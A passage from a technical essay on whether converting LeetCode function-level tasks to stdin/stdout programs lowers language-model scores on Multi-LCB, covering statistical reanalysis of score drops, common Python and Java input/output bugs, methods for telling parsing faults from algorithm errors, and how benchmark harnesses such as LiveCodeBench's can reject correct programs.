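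The average deviation ignores the direction of each change, and 16 of the 17 changes are drops. Ordinary variation should be about equally likely to raise or lower each score, in which case at least 16 drops would occur about once in 7,300 tries. The signed average is −3.2 points. The average deviation is 3.6 points, a little larger than reported. The ranking of the models is not quite stable, since Qwen3-235B-A22B moves from seventh to fifth among the eight models on the newest problems.

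The format could have lowered the Multi-LCB scores, but so could any other consistent difference between the Multi-LCB runs and the published ones.

### The drop on the converted tasks

These scores cover the whole benchmark, but the conversion changed only the LeetCode tasks. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks were converted and the overall score fell by 3 points. If nothing else changed, the three extra failures are all among the 40 converted tasks, so the score on those tasks fell by 3/40, or 7.5 points. In general, if a share f of the tasks was converted and the overall score changed by d points, the score on the converted tasks changed by d/f points.

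To find f, we need to know how many problems were function-level. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) counts 381 function-level problems among the 880 in version 5 of LiveCodeBench, or 43%. In May 2024 the benchmark had 235 among 511, or 46%. If version 5 kept all 511, then 146 of its 369 new problems (40%) were function-level. Most of the problems behind the nine older comparisons come from this newer group, so 40% is the better estimate for those comparisons.

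The share is less certain for the newest problems. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) says that the 175 problems added in version 6 come from AtCoder and LeetCode and that 80 of them are labeled hard, but it doesn't give the split by site. The table below assumes 40% throughout.

| Problems released | Comparisons | Average overall change (d) | Implied change on converted tasks (d/f) |
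|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–May 2025 | 8 | −2.3 | −5.7 |
| Oct 2024–Feb 2025 | 5 | −4.6 | −11.6 |
| Aug 2024–Feb 2025 | 4 | −3.2 | −7.9 |
| All | 17 | −3.2 | −7.9 |

If f were 30%, the implied change over all 17 comparisons would be −10.6 points, and if it were 50%, −6.4 points. The October group looks worst mainly because three of its five models are small. The four models in the table with 14 billion parameters or fewer lost 6.3 points on average, while the other thirteen rows lost 2.2. This may be because small models are less reliable at working out an unfamiliar input layout, though they may also be more sensitive to other settings.

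The division by f relies on the AtCoder tasks scoring the same in both sets of runs. If they also moved, by s points, then the overall change is

$$d = f\,c + (1-f)\,s$$

where c is the change on the converted tasks. With f = 0.4 and d = −3.2, every point that the AtCoder tasks lost takes 1.5 points off the drop on the converted ones. If the AtCoder tasks lost 1 point, the converted tasks lost 6.5. If they lost 3.2 points, so did the converted tasks, and the format cost nothing. Ivanova and colleagues compare only overall scores, so s is unknown.

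### Other explanations for the drop

Of the 17 published scores, four came from the LiveCodeBench leaderboard, four from the Qwen3 technical report, and nine from Hugging Face pages, where developers usually publish their own results. The leaderboard scores fell by an average of 1.5 points, and the other thirteen by 3.7. Developers have good reason to publish scores obtained with settings that suit their models, and an outside group that uses the same settings for every model will often get lower scores.

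Temperature is one such setting, and it affected Ivanova and colleagues' results. They used 0.2 for the comparison but also ran the newest problems at 0.6. The table shows how the eight comparisons on those problems change with the scores from 0.6.

| Model | Change at temperature 0.2 | Change at temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | −2.4 | −2.1 |
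| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −2.4 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | −8.0 | −6.9 |
| Average | −2.3 | −1.0 |

At a temperature of 0.6, three of the eight scores are higher than the published ones, and the implied drop on the converted tasks shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.4. Almost all of the remaining drop comes from one model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. The published runs may have used various temperatures, so the 0.6 scores aren't necessarily the fairer comparison. Still, changing only the temperature can remove more than half of the drop that appears to come from the format.

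Low temperatures may be a particular problem for reasoning models, which can get stuck repeating themselves. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) switched to a temperature of 0.6 when it let a small Qwen model reason at length, because the model looped when it always took the most likely next token. OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron's ten Multi-LCB runs varied by about 12 points at 0.2 and by less than 4 at 0.6. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have two of the three largest drops in the full table, gained 4.2 and 2.4 points on the newest problems when the temperature rose to 0.6. The same gains on the older problems would account for half of Qwen3-8B's drop and a third of Qwen3-14B's.

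Even the software that runs the model can affect the score. The same paper compares several ways of running one small model on 40 LiveCodeBench problems with identical prompts. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the model solved 8, 9 or 11 problems depending on the software. This is a harsh test, because more than half of the answers hit the limit in each case, but the scores differed by up to 7.5 percentage points with the same model, prompts and format.

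LiveCodeBench's harness replaces stdin with a stand-in, and *GVS5H* (2026) found that the harness marks some correct programs wrong. If this flaw made the published scores on AtCoder tasks too low and Multi-LCB's harness doesn't share it, s would be positive and the real drop on the converted tasks would be larger than the estimate.

Chance matters most for single models. The newest set seems to have 131 tasks, since its pass@10 scores match multiples of 1/131 (for example, 87.0% is 114 of 131). If a model solves 60% of such problems in the long run, its score on 131 of them has a standard error of 4.3 points, so it could easily be 8 points too high or too low. Much of this error cancels out here because both runs use the same tasks, but the model's answers still vary randomly. That variation moved the Python scores by about 3 points from run to run for most of the eight models. Dividing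 by f turns 3 points into 7.5, so the Qwen3 thinking model's change of −0.1 doesn't rule out a drop of several points on its converted tasks. However, its score also stayed within half a point of the published one at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0.

The 17 rows are also far from independent. Two models appear twice, on overlapping or neighboring sets of problems. Nine rows are Qwen3 models, and six more are Qwen2.5-Coder or models that other groups trained further from Qwen2.5. A quirk in how Qwen models respond to one prompt or setting could push 15 rows in the same direction. The 1-in-7,300 figure makes random variation between runs an unlikely cause of the drops, but it doesn't show whether the format or a shared quirk caused them.

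Ivanova and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the same paper. They list as a limitation of their benchmark that models may fail problems they can solve because they have trouble parsing the input or following the output format. They also say that the conversion may change a task's difficulty, by different amounts in different languages. They inspected about 500 tasks by hand, but they were looking for features that depend on the programming language, and that check would not reveal an awkward input layout.

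I think the format alone probably lowers scores slightly, because the drops are so consistent and an unfamiliar layout without a function signature should cause at least a few mistakes. I estimate the loss at 2 to 8 points on the converted tasks for the models in this comparison, all from 2025 or earlier, with the strongest near or below the bottom of that range. The loss is probably smaller still for the best models of late 2026, because they fail so few problems of this kind.

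### Other conversions of the same problems

Wang and colleagues converted every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises by Austin and colleagues, to stdin. They report pass rates of 66.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 85.0% for GPT-4o and 88.4% for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They did not also run the original function version, so we can't tell from these scores how much the conversion lowered pass rates. But Qwen3-4B failed only 11.6% of the converted problems, so the conversion lowered its pass rate by at most 11.6 points, and by that much only if it would have solved every problem as a function.

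Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also turned MBPP problems into stdin tasks, but had a language model rewrite each one. One original problem is to write a Python function that identifies non-prime numbers, and a test checks that `is_not_prime(2)` returns `False`. In the new version, the program reads an integer N that is at least 2 and prints "True" or "False" on a single line. They prompted the model to specify details such as the number of decimal places and the order of values. They used the rewritten problems for training and, like Wang and colleagues, did not score models on both versions.

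Comparing MBPP problems with versions rewritten for stdin and stdout would introduce its own bias. MBPP descriptions are often a single vague sentence, and a rewrite that specifies the output exactly may be easier to understand than the original. The stdin version could then score higher just because its description is clearer.

Changes in presentation can matter even when the task stays the same. *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (2023) tested models on 40 problems with the statements formatted in different ways, generating 100 programs for each. Codex solved more when the statement had more explicit formatting, while InstructGPT and ChatGPT did best with the raw HTML of the web page. Newer models may be less sensitive. Still, the LeetCode tasks in Multi-LCB have a second set of examples in a different notation, so the presentation changed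 along with the format.

Other groups that extended Python benchmarks to new languages kept the function format. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022) translated MBPP's problems into function signatures in each language, partly because a function that has already been started steers the model toward the right language, and also because the format seemed similar to how programmers use code suggestions. Each group needed only one format, which may be why scores for the same models on both formats are hard to find.

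### What a clean experiment would need

A clean experiment would start with a few hundred problems published after the tested models' training cutoffs. Older LeetCode problems would favor the function format, because the published solutions that a model may remember are functions. Each problem would need a function version and a stdin/stdout version with the same description, examples and hidden tests.

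Templates like those in EffiBench-X could supply the I/O code for the function-level version, so that both versions read the same input and use the same checker and time limit. AtCoder problems could also become function-level tasks, with the model given a signature and a template reading the original contest input. If models lose points only on the LeetCode problems converted to stdin, the cause is probably the layout used in the conversion, not stdin itself.

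The prompts have to differ because each must tell the model which format to write. In the LiveCodeBench prompts printed in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the stdin version asks for a function that reads stdin and prints the output, followed by a call to it. The function-level version asks the model not to call the function. The rest of the prompt can stay the same, as can the model version, temperature, token limit and the software that runs the model.

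A third version of each problem could help explain any gap by asking for a full program but supplying the lines that read and convert the input. If scores then matched those on the function version, the gap would come from reading the input. If they stayed low, the cause would more likely be printing the output or organizing a whole program.

Because each problem has a result in both formats, the analysis should count the problems where the results differ. McNemar's test does this, and the researchers behind *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) use it to compare prompts on the same 164 HumanEval problems. Let b be the number of problems that a model solves only as a function, and c the number it solves only as a full program. The test computes

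$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the format made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. The formula excludes problems that the model solves in both formats or in neither.

Suppose a model tries the 381 function-level problems from version 5 of LiveCodeBench in both formats. It solves 38 only as functions and 19 only as programs, a gap of 19 problems or 5 points. The test gives 19²/57 = 6.3, which is good evidence of a real difference. To show the size of the effect as well, *CodeAssay* (2026) gives the paired difference with a 95% interval calculated from the same counts. For n problems, that interval is

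$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which here gives 5.0 ± 3.9 points. If the model had instead tried two separate sets of 381 problems and solved about 60% of each, the uncertainty would be about ±7 points, and a 5-point gap could easily be chance.

The experiment also has to be big enough. The newest Multi-LCB set has only about 52 converted tasks, if they make up 40% of the set. If a model's two results again differ on 15% of tasks and the gap is 5 points, the model would solve about 5 tasks only as functions and 3 only as programs. Eight flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 73% of the time. Under the same assumptions, we would need about 470 problems to detect the gap in four experiments out of five.

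Running each problem several times reduces the randomness from the model's answers, but it doesn't add new problems. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) notes that McNemar's test treats repeated pairs from one task as independent when they aren't, so it also reports how many tasks gained and how many lost. For the two formats, we could calculate each problem's pass rate over, say, ten answers per format and then compare the rates problem by problem.

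## Where do programs fail when they read input and print answers?

Mistakes in I/O code are usually small, and many let the program finish normally with a wrong result. Published error counts suggest that these mistakes were fairly common in small models from 2024 and are much rarer in strong ones, although most counts cover only crashes.

The programs below all use the correct `count_pairs` function from the first section, so any fault lies in the I/O code. To save space, the examples leave out that function and the line `import sys`.

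### Reading the input

The sample input has two lines, `5 6` and `1 5 3 3 3`, and the correct answer is 4. Python's `input()` returns a single line, so a program that expects all the values at once gets only the first two numbers:

```python
n, k, *nums = map(int, input().split())
print(count_pairs(nums, k))
```

Here n becomes 5, k becomes 6 and the list stays empty, so the program prints 0. The fix is to read the whole input and split it at every space and line break:

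```python
n, k, *nums = map(int, sys.stdin.read().split())
print(count_pairs(nums, k))
```

This version also works if the test files spread the n numbers over several lines. But it fails when the input holds several test cases, as contest inputs often do, with the number of cases on the first line:

```
2
5 6
1 5 3 3 3
4 4
2 2 2 2
```

The correct output is 4 on one line and 6 on the next. The program above takes the 2 for n and the 5 for k, treats the other twelve numbers as the list, and prints 14. A program that reads line by line with `n, k = map(int, input().split())` crashes, because the first line has one number where the program expects two. Both need a loop over the test cases:

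```python
data = iter(sys.stdin.read().split())
for _ in range(int(next(data))):
    n, k = int(next(data)), int(next(data))
    nums = [int(next(data)) for _ in range(n)]
    print(count_pairs(nums, k))
```

Everything that a program reads from stdin starts out as text. This program forgets to convert it:

```python
n, k = input().split()
nums = input().split()
print(count_pairs(nums, k))
```

The function tries to subtract one piece of text from another, and Python stops with an error. An algorithm that added the numbers would not even crash, because Python joins "3" and "3" into "33". That never equals "6", so the program would print 0. Converting both lines fixes the problem:

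```python
n, k = map(int, input().split())
nums = list(map(int, input().split()))
print(count_pairs(nums, k))
```

A program can also fit the sample too closely. Every number in the sample list has one digit, so this program reads the list correctly, one character at a time:

```python
n, k = map(int, input().split())
nums = [int(c) for c in input() if c.isdigit()]
print(count_pairs(nums, k))
```

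It prints 4 for the sample. But if the list is `10 2 7` and k is 12, it reads the numbers 1, 0, 2 and 7 and prints 0, although 10 and 2 make a pair. The fix is to split the line at its spaces:

```python
nums = [int(t) for t in input().split()]
```

A program can also read the values in the wrong order. If n and k are equal in the only sample, a program that swaps them still passes it.

Blank lines cause trouble for programs that rely on an exact number of lines:

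```python
first, second = sys.stdin.read().split("\n")
n, k = map(int, first.split())
nums = list(map(int, second.split()))
print(count_pairs(nums, k))
```

A text file usually ends with a line break, so the split produces a third, empty piece, and Python stops because it has three values for two names. If a harness feeds in the same text without the final line break, the program works. Removing blank space from both ends first makes the program work either way:

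```python
first, second = sys.stdin.read().strip().split("\n")
```

When a tool converts function arguments into lines of text, an empty list becomes a blank line. A program that skips blank lines will then read the next argument as the list.

The last input mistake is reading correctly but too slowly:

```python
data = sys.stdin.read().split()
n, k = int(data.pop(0)), int(data.pop(0))
nums = [int(data.pop(0)) for _ in range(n)]
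print(count_pairs(nums, k))
```

Removing the first item of a Python list moves every other item forward by one place. With 200,000 numbers this adds up to about 20 billion moves, which can exceed the time limit, even though `count_pairs` itself needs only 200,000 steps. Taking the values by position avoids the moves:

```python
n, k = int(data[0]), int(data[1])
nums = [int(t) for t in data[2:2 + n]]
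```

Qing and colleagues analyzed slow code and attributed 5.3% to 17.5% of cases to I/O, depending on the model. I/O was the smallest of five categories for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the third largest for GPT-4o. Slow algorithms accounted for 28% to 37%. These percentages are shares of the causes of slowness, so they don't measure how many programs ran out of time because of I/O.

### Printing the answer

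When there are several test cases, a program may collect the answers in a list and print them at the end:

```python
data = iter(sys.stdin.read().split())
answers = []
for _ in range(int(next(data))):
    n, k = int(next(data)), int(next(data))
    answers.append(count_pairs([int(next(data)) for _ in range(n)], k))
print(answers)
```

For the two test cases above, this prints `[4, 6]`, with brackets and a comma. Printing `4 6` on one line would satisfy a harness that ignores the difference between spaces and line breaks, but a stricter one would reject it. The safe version follows the statement and puts each answer on its own line:

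```python
print(*answers, sep="\n")
```

Some problems ask for a word. Suppose the program should print "Yes" if at least one pair sums to k, and "No" otherwise:

```python
n, k, *nums = map(int, sys.stdin.read().split())
print(count_pairs(nums, k) > 0)
```

This prints `True`. Changing it to `YES` would still fail an exact comparison, so the program has to copy the spelling in the statement:

```python
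print("Yes" if count_pairs(nums, k) > 0 else "No")
```

Decimal answers need enough digits. Suppose the task is to print the fraction of all pairs that sum to k, and the contest accepts an error of up to one millionth:

```python
n, k, *nums = map(int, sys.stdin.read().split())
print(round(count_pairs(nums, k) / (n * (n - 1) / 2), 2))
```

For the list `1 5 3` and k = 6, one of the three pairs qualifies, and the program prints 0.33, which is too far from one third. Printing ten decimal places solves this:

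```python
print(f"{count_pairs(nums, k) / (n * (n - 1) / 2):.10f}")
```

It also avoids another trap. By default, Python prints 0.00002 as `2e-05`, a notation that some harnesses may not accept.

Programmers often print intermediate values while they look for a bug, and models sometimes leave such lines in the answer:

```python
n, k, *nums = map(int, sys.stdin.read().split())
print("nums =", nums)
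print(count_pairs(nums, k))
```

The output now has an extra line that the test does not expect. Deleting the line is the simplest fix. To keep it, the program can send it to standard error, a separate stream that tests normally ignore:

```python
print("nums =", nums, file=sys.stderr)
```

Prompting the user for input also causes failures, because a call such as `input("Enter n and k: ")` prints its message to stdout, where it becomes part of the answer.

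Finally, a program may compute the right answer and never print it:

```python
def main():
    n, k, *nums = map(int, sys.stdin.read().split())
    return count_pairs(nums, k)

main()
```

Returning the answer is correct in a function-level task because the harness collects the value. In this program nothing collects it, so the output is empty. The last line should be `print(main())`.

### Why a wrong answer can hide a parsing fault

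A harness marks each failed program as a runtime error (it crashed), a timeout, or a wrong answer (it finished with the wrong output). In compiled languages, a program may also fail to compile. Of the eleven mistakes above, eight end in a wrong answer, two in a crash and one in a timeout. A wrong algorithm also usually ends in a wrong answer, so we can't tell from the verdict alone whether the program misread its input or solved the problem badly.

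The same mistake can lead to different verdicts in different languages. This Java code reads the input of the pair problem:

```java
BufferedReader in = new BufferedReader(new InputStreamReader(System.in));
StringTokenizer st = new StringTokenizer(in.readLine());
int n = Integer.parseInt(st.nextToken());
int k = Integer.parseInt(st.nextToken());
st = new StringTokenizer(in.readLine());
int[] nums = new int[n];
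for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) nums[i] = Integer.parseInt(st.nextToken());
```

If the numbers are spread over several lines, `nextToken` runs out of values on the second line and stops the program with an error. A Python program that reads only the second line gets an incomplete list and prints a wrong count without reporting an error.

C and C++ hide even more input mistakes, because their usual input functions, `scanf` and `cin`, skip spaces and blank lines and don't stop the program when a read fails. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) use this to explain why misread input caused 25.8% of runtime errors in Java programs written by language models and 22.2% in Rust, but only 4.3% in C++ and 1.2% in C. Some of the C and C++ programs that misread their input presumably finished with wrong answers, which the study did not classify.

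The harness can also record the wrong verdict. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, tested twelve models on contest-style problems in Python, with one harness that recorded every crash as a wrong answer. To correct their figures, they reran a random sample of 300 failures that this harness had labeled as wrong answers. They found that 170 (57%) were crashes, 128 were real wrong answers, and two were programs right at the time limit.

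### What the verdicts show

Ivanova and colleagues sorted the failures of 16 models on Multi-LCB by type and language. Wrong answers were the most common failure for every model, in Python and in the other languages. The researchers conclude that the algorithm is the main obstacle and that compiling and parsing matter less. The results support the claim about compiling but are weak evidence about parsing, because the wrong answers may include programs that misread their input.

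They also found that runtime errors were far more frequent in Java, C# and Go than in Python. They take this as support for the idea that stdin exposes weak input handling, because these languages need wordier code to read and convert text. That probably explains some of the crashes, but Python also tolerates more mistakes that have nothing to do with input. Nogueira and colleagues show a Java program that crashes when it reads position −1 of an array, whereas Python would return the last item of the list and continue. In their data, such out-of-bounds errors caused 45.5% of Java's runtime errors, far more than misread input did.

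The results also suggest that longer code for reading input does little to lower strong models' pass rates. On Multi-LCB's newest problems, GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort solved 71.1% in Python, 70.4% in Java and 69.9% in Go. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 solved 74.0% in Python and 73.9% in Java, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 did slightly better in Java than in Python. Qwen and DeepSeek did much worse in Go, at 56.7% and 55.0%. If long input code were the cause, their Java scores should have dropped too.

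*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) reports verdicts for Python programs written by GPT-4o and a Claude model. GPT-4o had 199 failures, including 183 wrong answers and 10 crashes. Claude had 115, including 80 wrong answers, 31 programs that did not compile, and 3 crashes. The paper links the compile failures to long written reasoning that broke the answer format. Even if misread input caused every crash, crashes would account for only 5% of GPT-4o's failures and 3% of Claude's. The paper calls the two models' failures overwhelmingly logical, but it infers this from the verdicts, as the Multi-LCB breakdown does.

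### Older and smaller models

Nogueira and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on input mistakes. They collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models had written these programs in C, C++, Java and Rust for 1,651 contest problems. GPT-4.1 mini then sorted the errors by cause. One cause, "incorrect input processing", means that the program made a wrong assumption about the input format.

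The table shows the Java results for the basic prompt. The last column gives input crashes as a share of the 8,255 Java programs each model wrote on its first attempts (five per problem). If the crash counts include later attempts, the true shares are lower.

| Model | Runtime errors | Caused by misread input | Share of runtime errors | Share of all Java programs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 913 | 297 | 32.5% | 3.6% |
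| Qwen2.5 14B | 924 | 249 | 26.9% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 772 | 169 | 21.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 548 | 152 | 27.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 345 | 79 | 22.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 417 | 71 | 17.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 132 | 28 | 21.2% | 0.3% |

The first four models are small open models from 2024, and the other three are larger or newer. Misread input causes between a sixth and a third of the runtime errors for all seven, but the number of these crashes falls by a factor of ten from the top row to the bottom. The better models make fewer mistakes of every kind, so the share of errors doesn't reflect most of the improvement.

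Problem difficulty has a similar effect. Across all four languages, misread input caused 25.8% of the runtime errors on the easiest problems and 10.9% on the hardest. Harder problems give a program more ways to crash for other reasons, such as running past the end of an array or recursing too deeply, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean their input is simpler.

These figures probably miss some cases. In a sample of 75 Rust crashes, the researchers attributed 28 (37%) to misread input, and GPT-4.1 mini found only about two thirds of those 28. The true share in Rust is therefore probably above the reported 22.2%. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the human labels on 91% of the sampled Java runtime errors, so the table should be more reliable for Java.

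Even 3.6% of programs is a sizable loss for a mistake unrelated to the algorithm. It falls within the 2 to 8 point loss that the Multi-LCB comparison suggested for the full-program format, and silent misreadings would add to it. But the two figures come from different languages and problems, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### Newer models

For stronger models from 2025, the evidence suggests that failures come mostly from the algorithm. Sharifloo and colleagues inspected the 35 LiveCodeBench problems that all six of their models failed, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. They found formatting mistakes in 10 of them, meaning that a correct algorithm failed because of strict input or output requirements. In one case, the tests required quotation marks around the answer, as in `"23"`, but the models produced only the digits.

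They also found flawed or incomplete algorithms in 31 of the 35 problems, so at most four of the ten problems with formatting mistakes had no algorithm errors from any model. Formatting mistakes also occur in function-level tasks. In the hard part of BigCodeBench, which is entirely function-level, they appeared in 32 of the 76 tasks that every model failed. Some of those tasks involve writing files, and the tests can reject a file for details such as its column names.

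*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark that olympiad medalists helped to analyze, compares the failed submissions of OpenAI's o3-mini with those of human contestants on 125 problems. Humans made all the I/O format errors. The model made 34 more algorithm logic errors than the humans but 25 fewer implementation errors, and its programs almost never crashed.

o3-mini had 45 more submissions that failed the sample cases in the problem statement than the humans had. A misread input format would often cause such failures, but the humans' chance to test their programs could also explain the gap. Human contestants can run the samples before they submit and would normally fix a program that fails them. A model that writes its answer without running it can't do that, so a program with a wrong algorithm would also reach the judge and fail the samples.

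Sayeedi and colleagues provide the newest figures, from twelve models ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of their benchmark consists of NP-complete problems, which have no known algorithm that stays fast on large inputs. On that half, crashes made up 44.1% of failed tests after the correction for mislabeled verdicts. Among the 170 crashes in their sample, they attributed 27.1% to misread input formats and 48.3% to malformed code, such as answers cut off before the end. Misread input would then account for about 12% of the failed tests (0.271 × 0.441).

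That estimate is probably too high for ordinary contest problems, even leaving silent misreadings aside. A language model had deliberately rewritten the problem statements to make them harder to recognize, and the rewrites described the input and output in less familiar words. The researchers sorted crashes by the type of error Python reported, so an `IndexError`, for example, counts as a misread even though a mistake in the algorithm can also cause one. The figure also counts failed tests, so a program that misreads its input can add a failure for every test it runs. And the sample pools all twelve models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the easier half of the benchmark and Gemma 3 4B solved 16.4%, so the weaker models contributed far more failures.

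Even a recent model can fail many problems that it solves with a better prompt. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method to improve a prompt for Codeforces problems. The first version told DeepSeek V4 Flash to think step by step and follow the required output format. The best version added line-by-line rules for reading input, instructions for the output, and reminders to choose an algorithm and check edge cases. On 50 validation problems, the model's score rose from 20% to 82%.

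The model and the problems stayed the same, so most of the failures under the first prompt can't have come from a lack of ability. But the new prompt changed several things at once, so the I/O rules may account for much of the gain or only a little. The researchers also chose the prompt because it scored best on these 50 problems, so the 82% is somewhat inflated.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Misread input probably crashes well under 1% of the contest programs those models write, judging by the 0.3% for GPT-OSS 120B in Java. It is unknown how often their programs misread input without crashing, but this is unlikely to be much more common, since the models solve about 90% of contest problems.

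### Telling a parsing fault from a wrong algorithm

One approach is to read the failed programs. For *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025), annotators examined the 75 of 80 submissions that a contest judge had rejected. They checked entry points and output behavior as well as the algorithm, and built error categories from 60 of the programs before testing them on the other 15. This is slow, so it suits small samples, and the categories need to be specific enough to identify input and output faults. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) separates wrong algorithms from sound ideas with implementation or reasoning bugs, so a parsing fault would be grouped with other coding errors.

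A more direct test is to rerun the same algorithm with correct I/O code. Suppose a model's program for the pair problem fails. A researcher copies the lines that compute the answer, unchanged, into a function that takes the list and k. A tested template then reads the input, calls the function and prints the result. If this version passes all the hidden tests, the fault was in the model's I/O code.

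The researcher can also do the reverse and combine the model's I/O code with an algorithm that is known to be correct. This matters because a program can have both kinds of fault, and such a program would still fail with correct I/O code. Together, the two runs give four possible results:

| Model's algorithm, correct I/O code | Correct algorithm, model's I/O code | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | I/O code only |
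| Fails | Passes | Algorithm only |
| Fails | Fails | Both |
| Passes | Passes | The two parts don't fit together |

The case in the last row could happen if, for example, the I/O code numbers positions from 0 and the algorithm expects them to start at 1.

Benchmarks already contain most of what this needs. Qing and colleagues collected at least one correct solution for every full-program problem in EffiBench-X, and each solution includes working I/O code. The main difficulty is that many contest programs read and compute in the same loop, so the two parts can't be separated cleanly. A person or a language model has to separate them, and a language model might also fix the algorithm in the process. Applying the same procedure to programs that already pass would at least show whether the separation breaks working code.

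For mixed programs, it may be easier to leave the code in place and add a line that prints the input values after the program reads them. Printing them to standard error keeps the answer unchanged. If the printed values differ from those in the test file, the program misread its input. To check the output, the researcher can compare the answers again, ignoring case, spacing and small decimal differences. A program that passes only this looser comparison has a formatting fault.

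A random sample of 150 failures would be enough to tell whether I/O code causes a small part of the failures or most of them. If 10% of the sample were I/O faults, the uncertainty would be about 5 percentage points either way. But the reference solution must first pass in the same harness, because some harnesses reject correct programs.

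## When is the test set-up to blame for a failure?

Test harnesses reject some correct programs. Most of the documented faults affect only full programs, because running a program takes more steps than calling a function. The faults measured on LiveCodeBench would change a score by less than 2 points. Others have no published figure, and in one reported case a sandbox rejected almost half of the correct programs it ran. Harnesses also accept wrong programs when the tests are weak. This affects both formats and is probably the larger source of error on older benchmarks.

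### How a harness runs each format

*rStar-Coder* (2025), which presents a Microsoft dataset of 418,000 contest problems for training models, prints its test code for both formats. For a full program, the harness starts a new Python process, much as a contest judge would. Slightly simplified, the code looks like this:

```python
import resource, subprocess

def cap_memory():
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_AS, (MAX_MEMORY, MAX_MEMORY))

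def run_program(code, test_input):
    done = subprocess.run(
        ["python3", "-c", code],   # start a new Python process
        input=test_input,          # feed the test's text to stdin
        capture_output=True,       # collect the printed text
        text=True,
        timeout=TIMEOUT,           # kill the process if it takes too long
        preexec_fn=cap_memory)     # limit its memory
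    return done.returncode == 0, done.stdout
```

A program that crashes exits with a nonzero return code, so it fails even if it printed the right answer first. The published version returns the same word, "Exception", for a timeout and for a process that failed to start, so the results don't distinguish a slow program from a broken set-up.

To test a function, the harness loads the model's code into its own process and calls the function by name:

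```python
import json, types

def run_function(code, name, test_input):
    module = types.ModuleType("tmp_sol")
    exec(code, module.__dict__)              # load the model's code
    args = [json.loads(line) for line in test_input.split("\n")]
    return getattr(module, name)(*args)      # call the function
```

Each line of the test input holds one argument in JSON. For the pair problem, the line `[1, 5, 3, 3, 3]` becomes a list and the line `6` becomes an integer. The harness compares the returned value with the expected one and ignores anything the function prints, so a leftover debugging print that would make a full program fail does no harm. Some function harnesses also block input. The one that All Hands AI documents for its coding agent replaces standard input with a stream that raises an error when a program reads from it.

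Starting a new process for every test takes time, which may be why many harnesses run full programs inside their own process too. LiveCodeBench's harness does this. Its developers adapted the checker that came with APPS, simplifying it and fixing edge cases that it did not handle, according to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The harness turns the whole program into a function, swaps stdin and stdout for stand-ins, and calls the function. In outline:

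```python
import io, sys

def run_inside(program, test_input):
    sys.stdin = io.StringIO(test_input)   # stand-in that holds the test input
    sys.stdout = io.StringIO()            # stand-in that collects printed text
    try:
        program()                         # the model's code, now a function
        return sys.stdout.getvalue()
    finally:
        sys.stdin, sys.stdout = sys.__stdin__, sys.__stdout__
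```

Several faults come from the ways in which this differs from a real process.

### Code under a main guard

Python programmers often put the call that starts a program under a condition called a main guard:

```python
def main():
    n, k, *nums = map(int, sys.stdin.read().split())
    print(count_pairs(nums, k))

if __name__ == "__main__":
    main()
```

A test harness can fail a correct Python program that calls `main` only under the guard `if __name__ == "__main__":`. Python sets `__name__` to `"__main__"` when someone runs the program directly, and to the module's name when other code imports it. If the harness runs the program directly in a separate process, the guard is true and the program prints its answer. If the harness loads the same text as a module called `tmp_sol`, the guard is false, `main` never runs, and the harness records the empty output as a wrong answer. Function-level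 answers don't have this problem, because the harness calls the function itself.

Harness developers have mostly fixed the problem with main guards. If a program's last statement is a main guard, LiveCodeBench's code replaces the guard with the lines inside it. The test code in CCFlows' *testing_utils_codeforces.py*, which also derives from the APPS checker, sets `__name__` to `"__main__"` instead. Qodo, which makes the code generator AlphaCodium, says its test runner extracts the main block. Nobody seems to have published how many correct programs failed before these fixes.

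Turning the program into a function creates a new fault. This code works when it runs directly:

```python
total = 0

def add(x):
    global total
    total += x

add(4)
print(total)
```

When a test harness wraps a full program in a function, a top-level variable such as `total` becomes local to that function. A `global total` statement in the program still refers to the top level of the module, where `total` no longer exists, so Python raises an error. The harness will reject correct programs that use `global` unless it handles them separately. Function-level answers don't need this wrapper.

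### Stand-ins that lack parts of the real stdin

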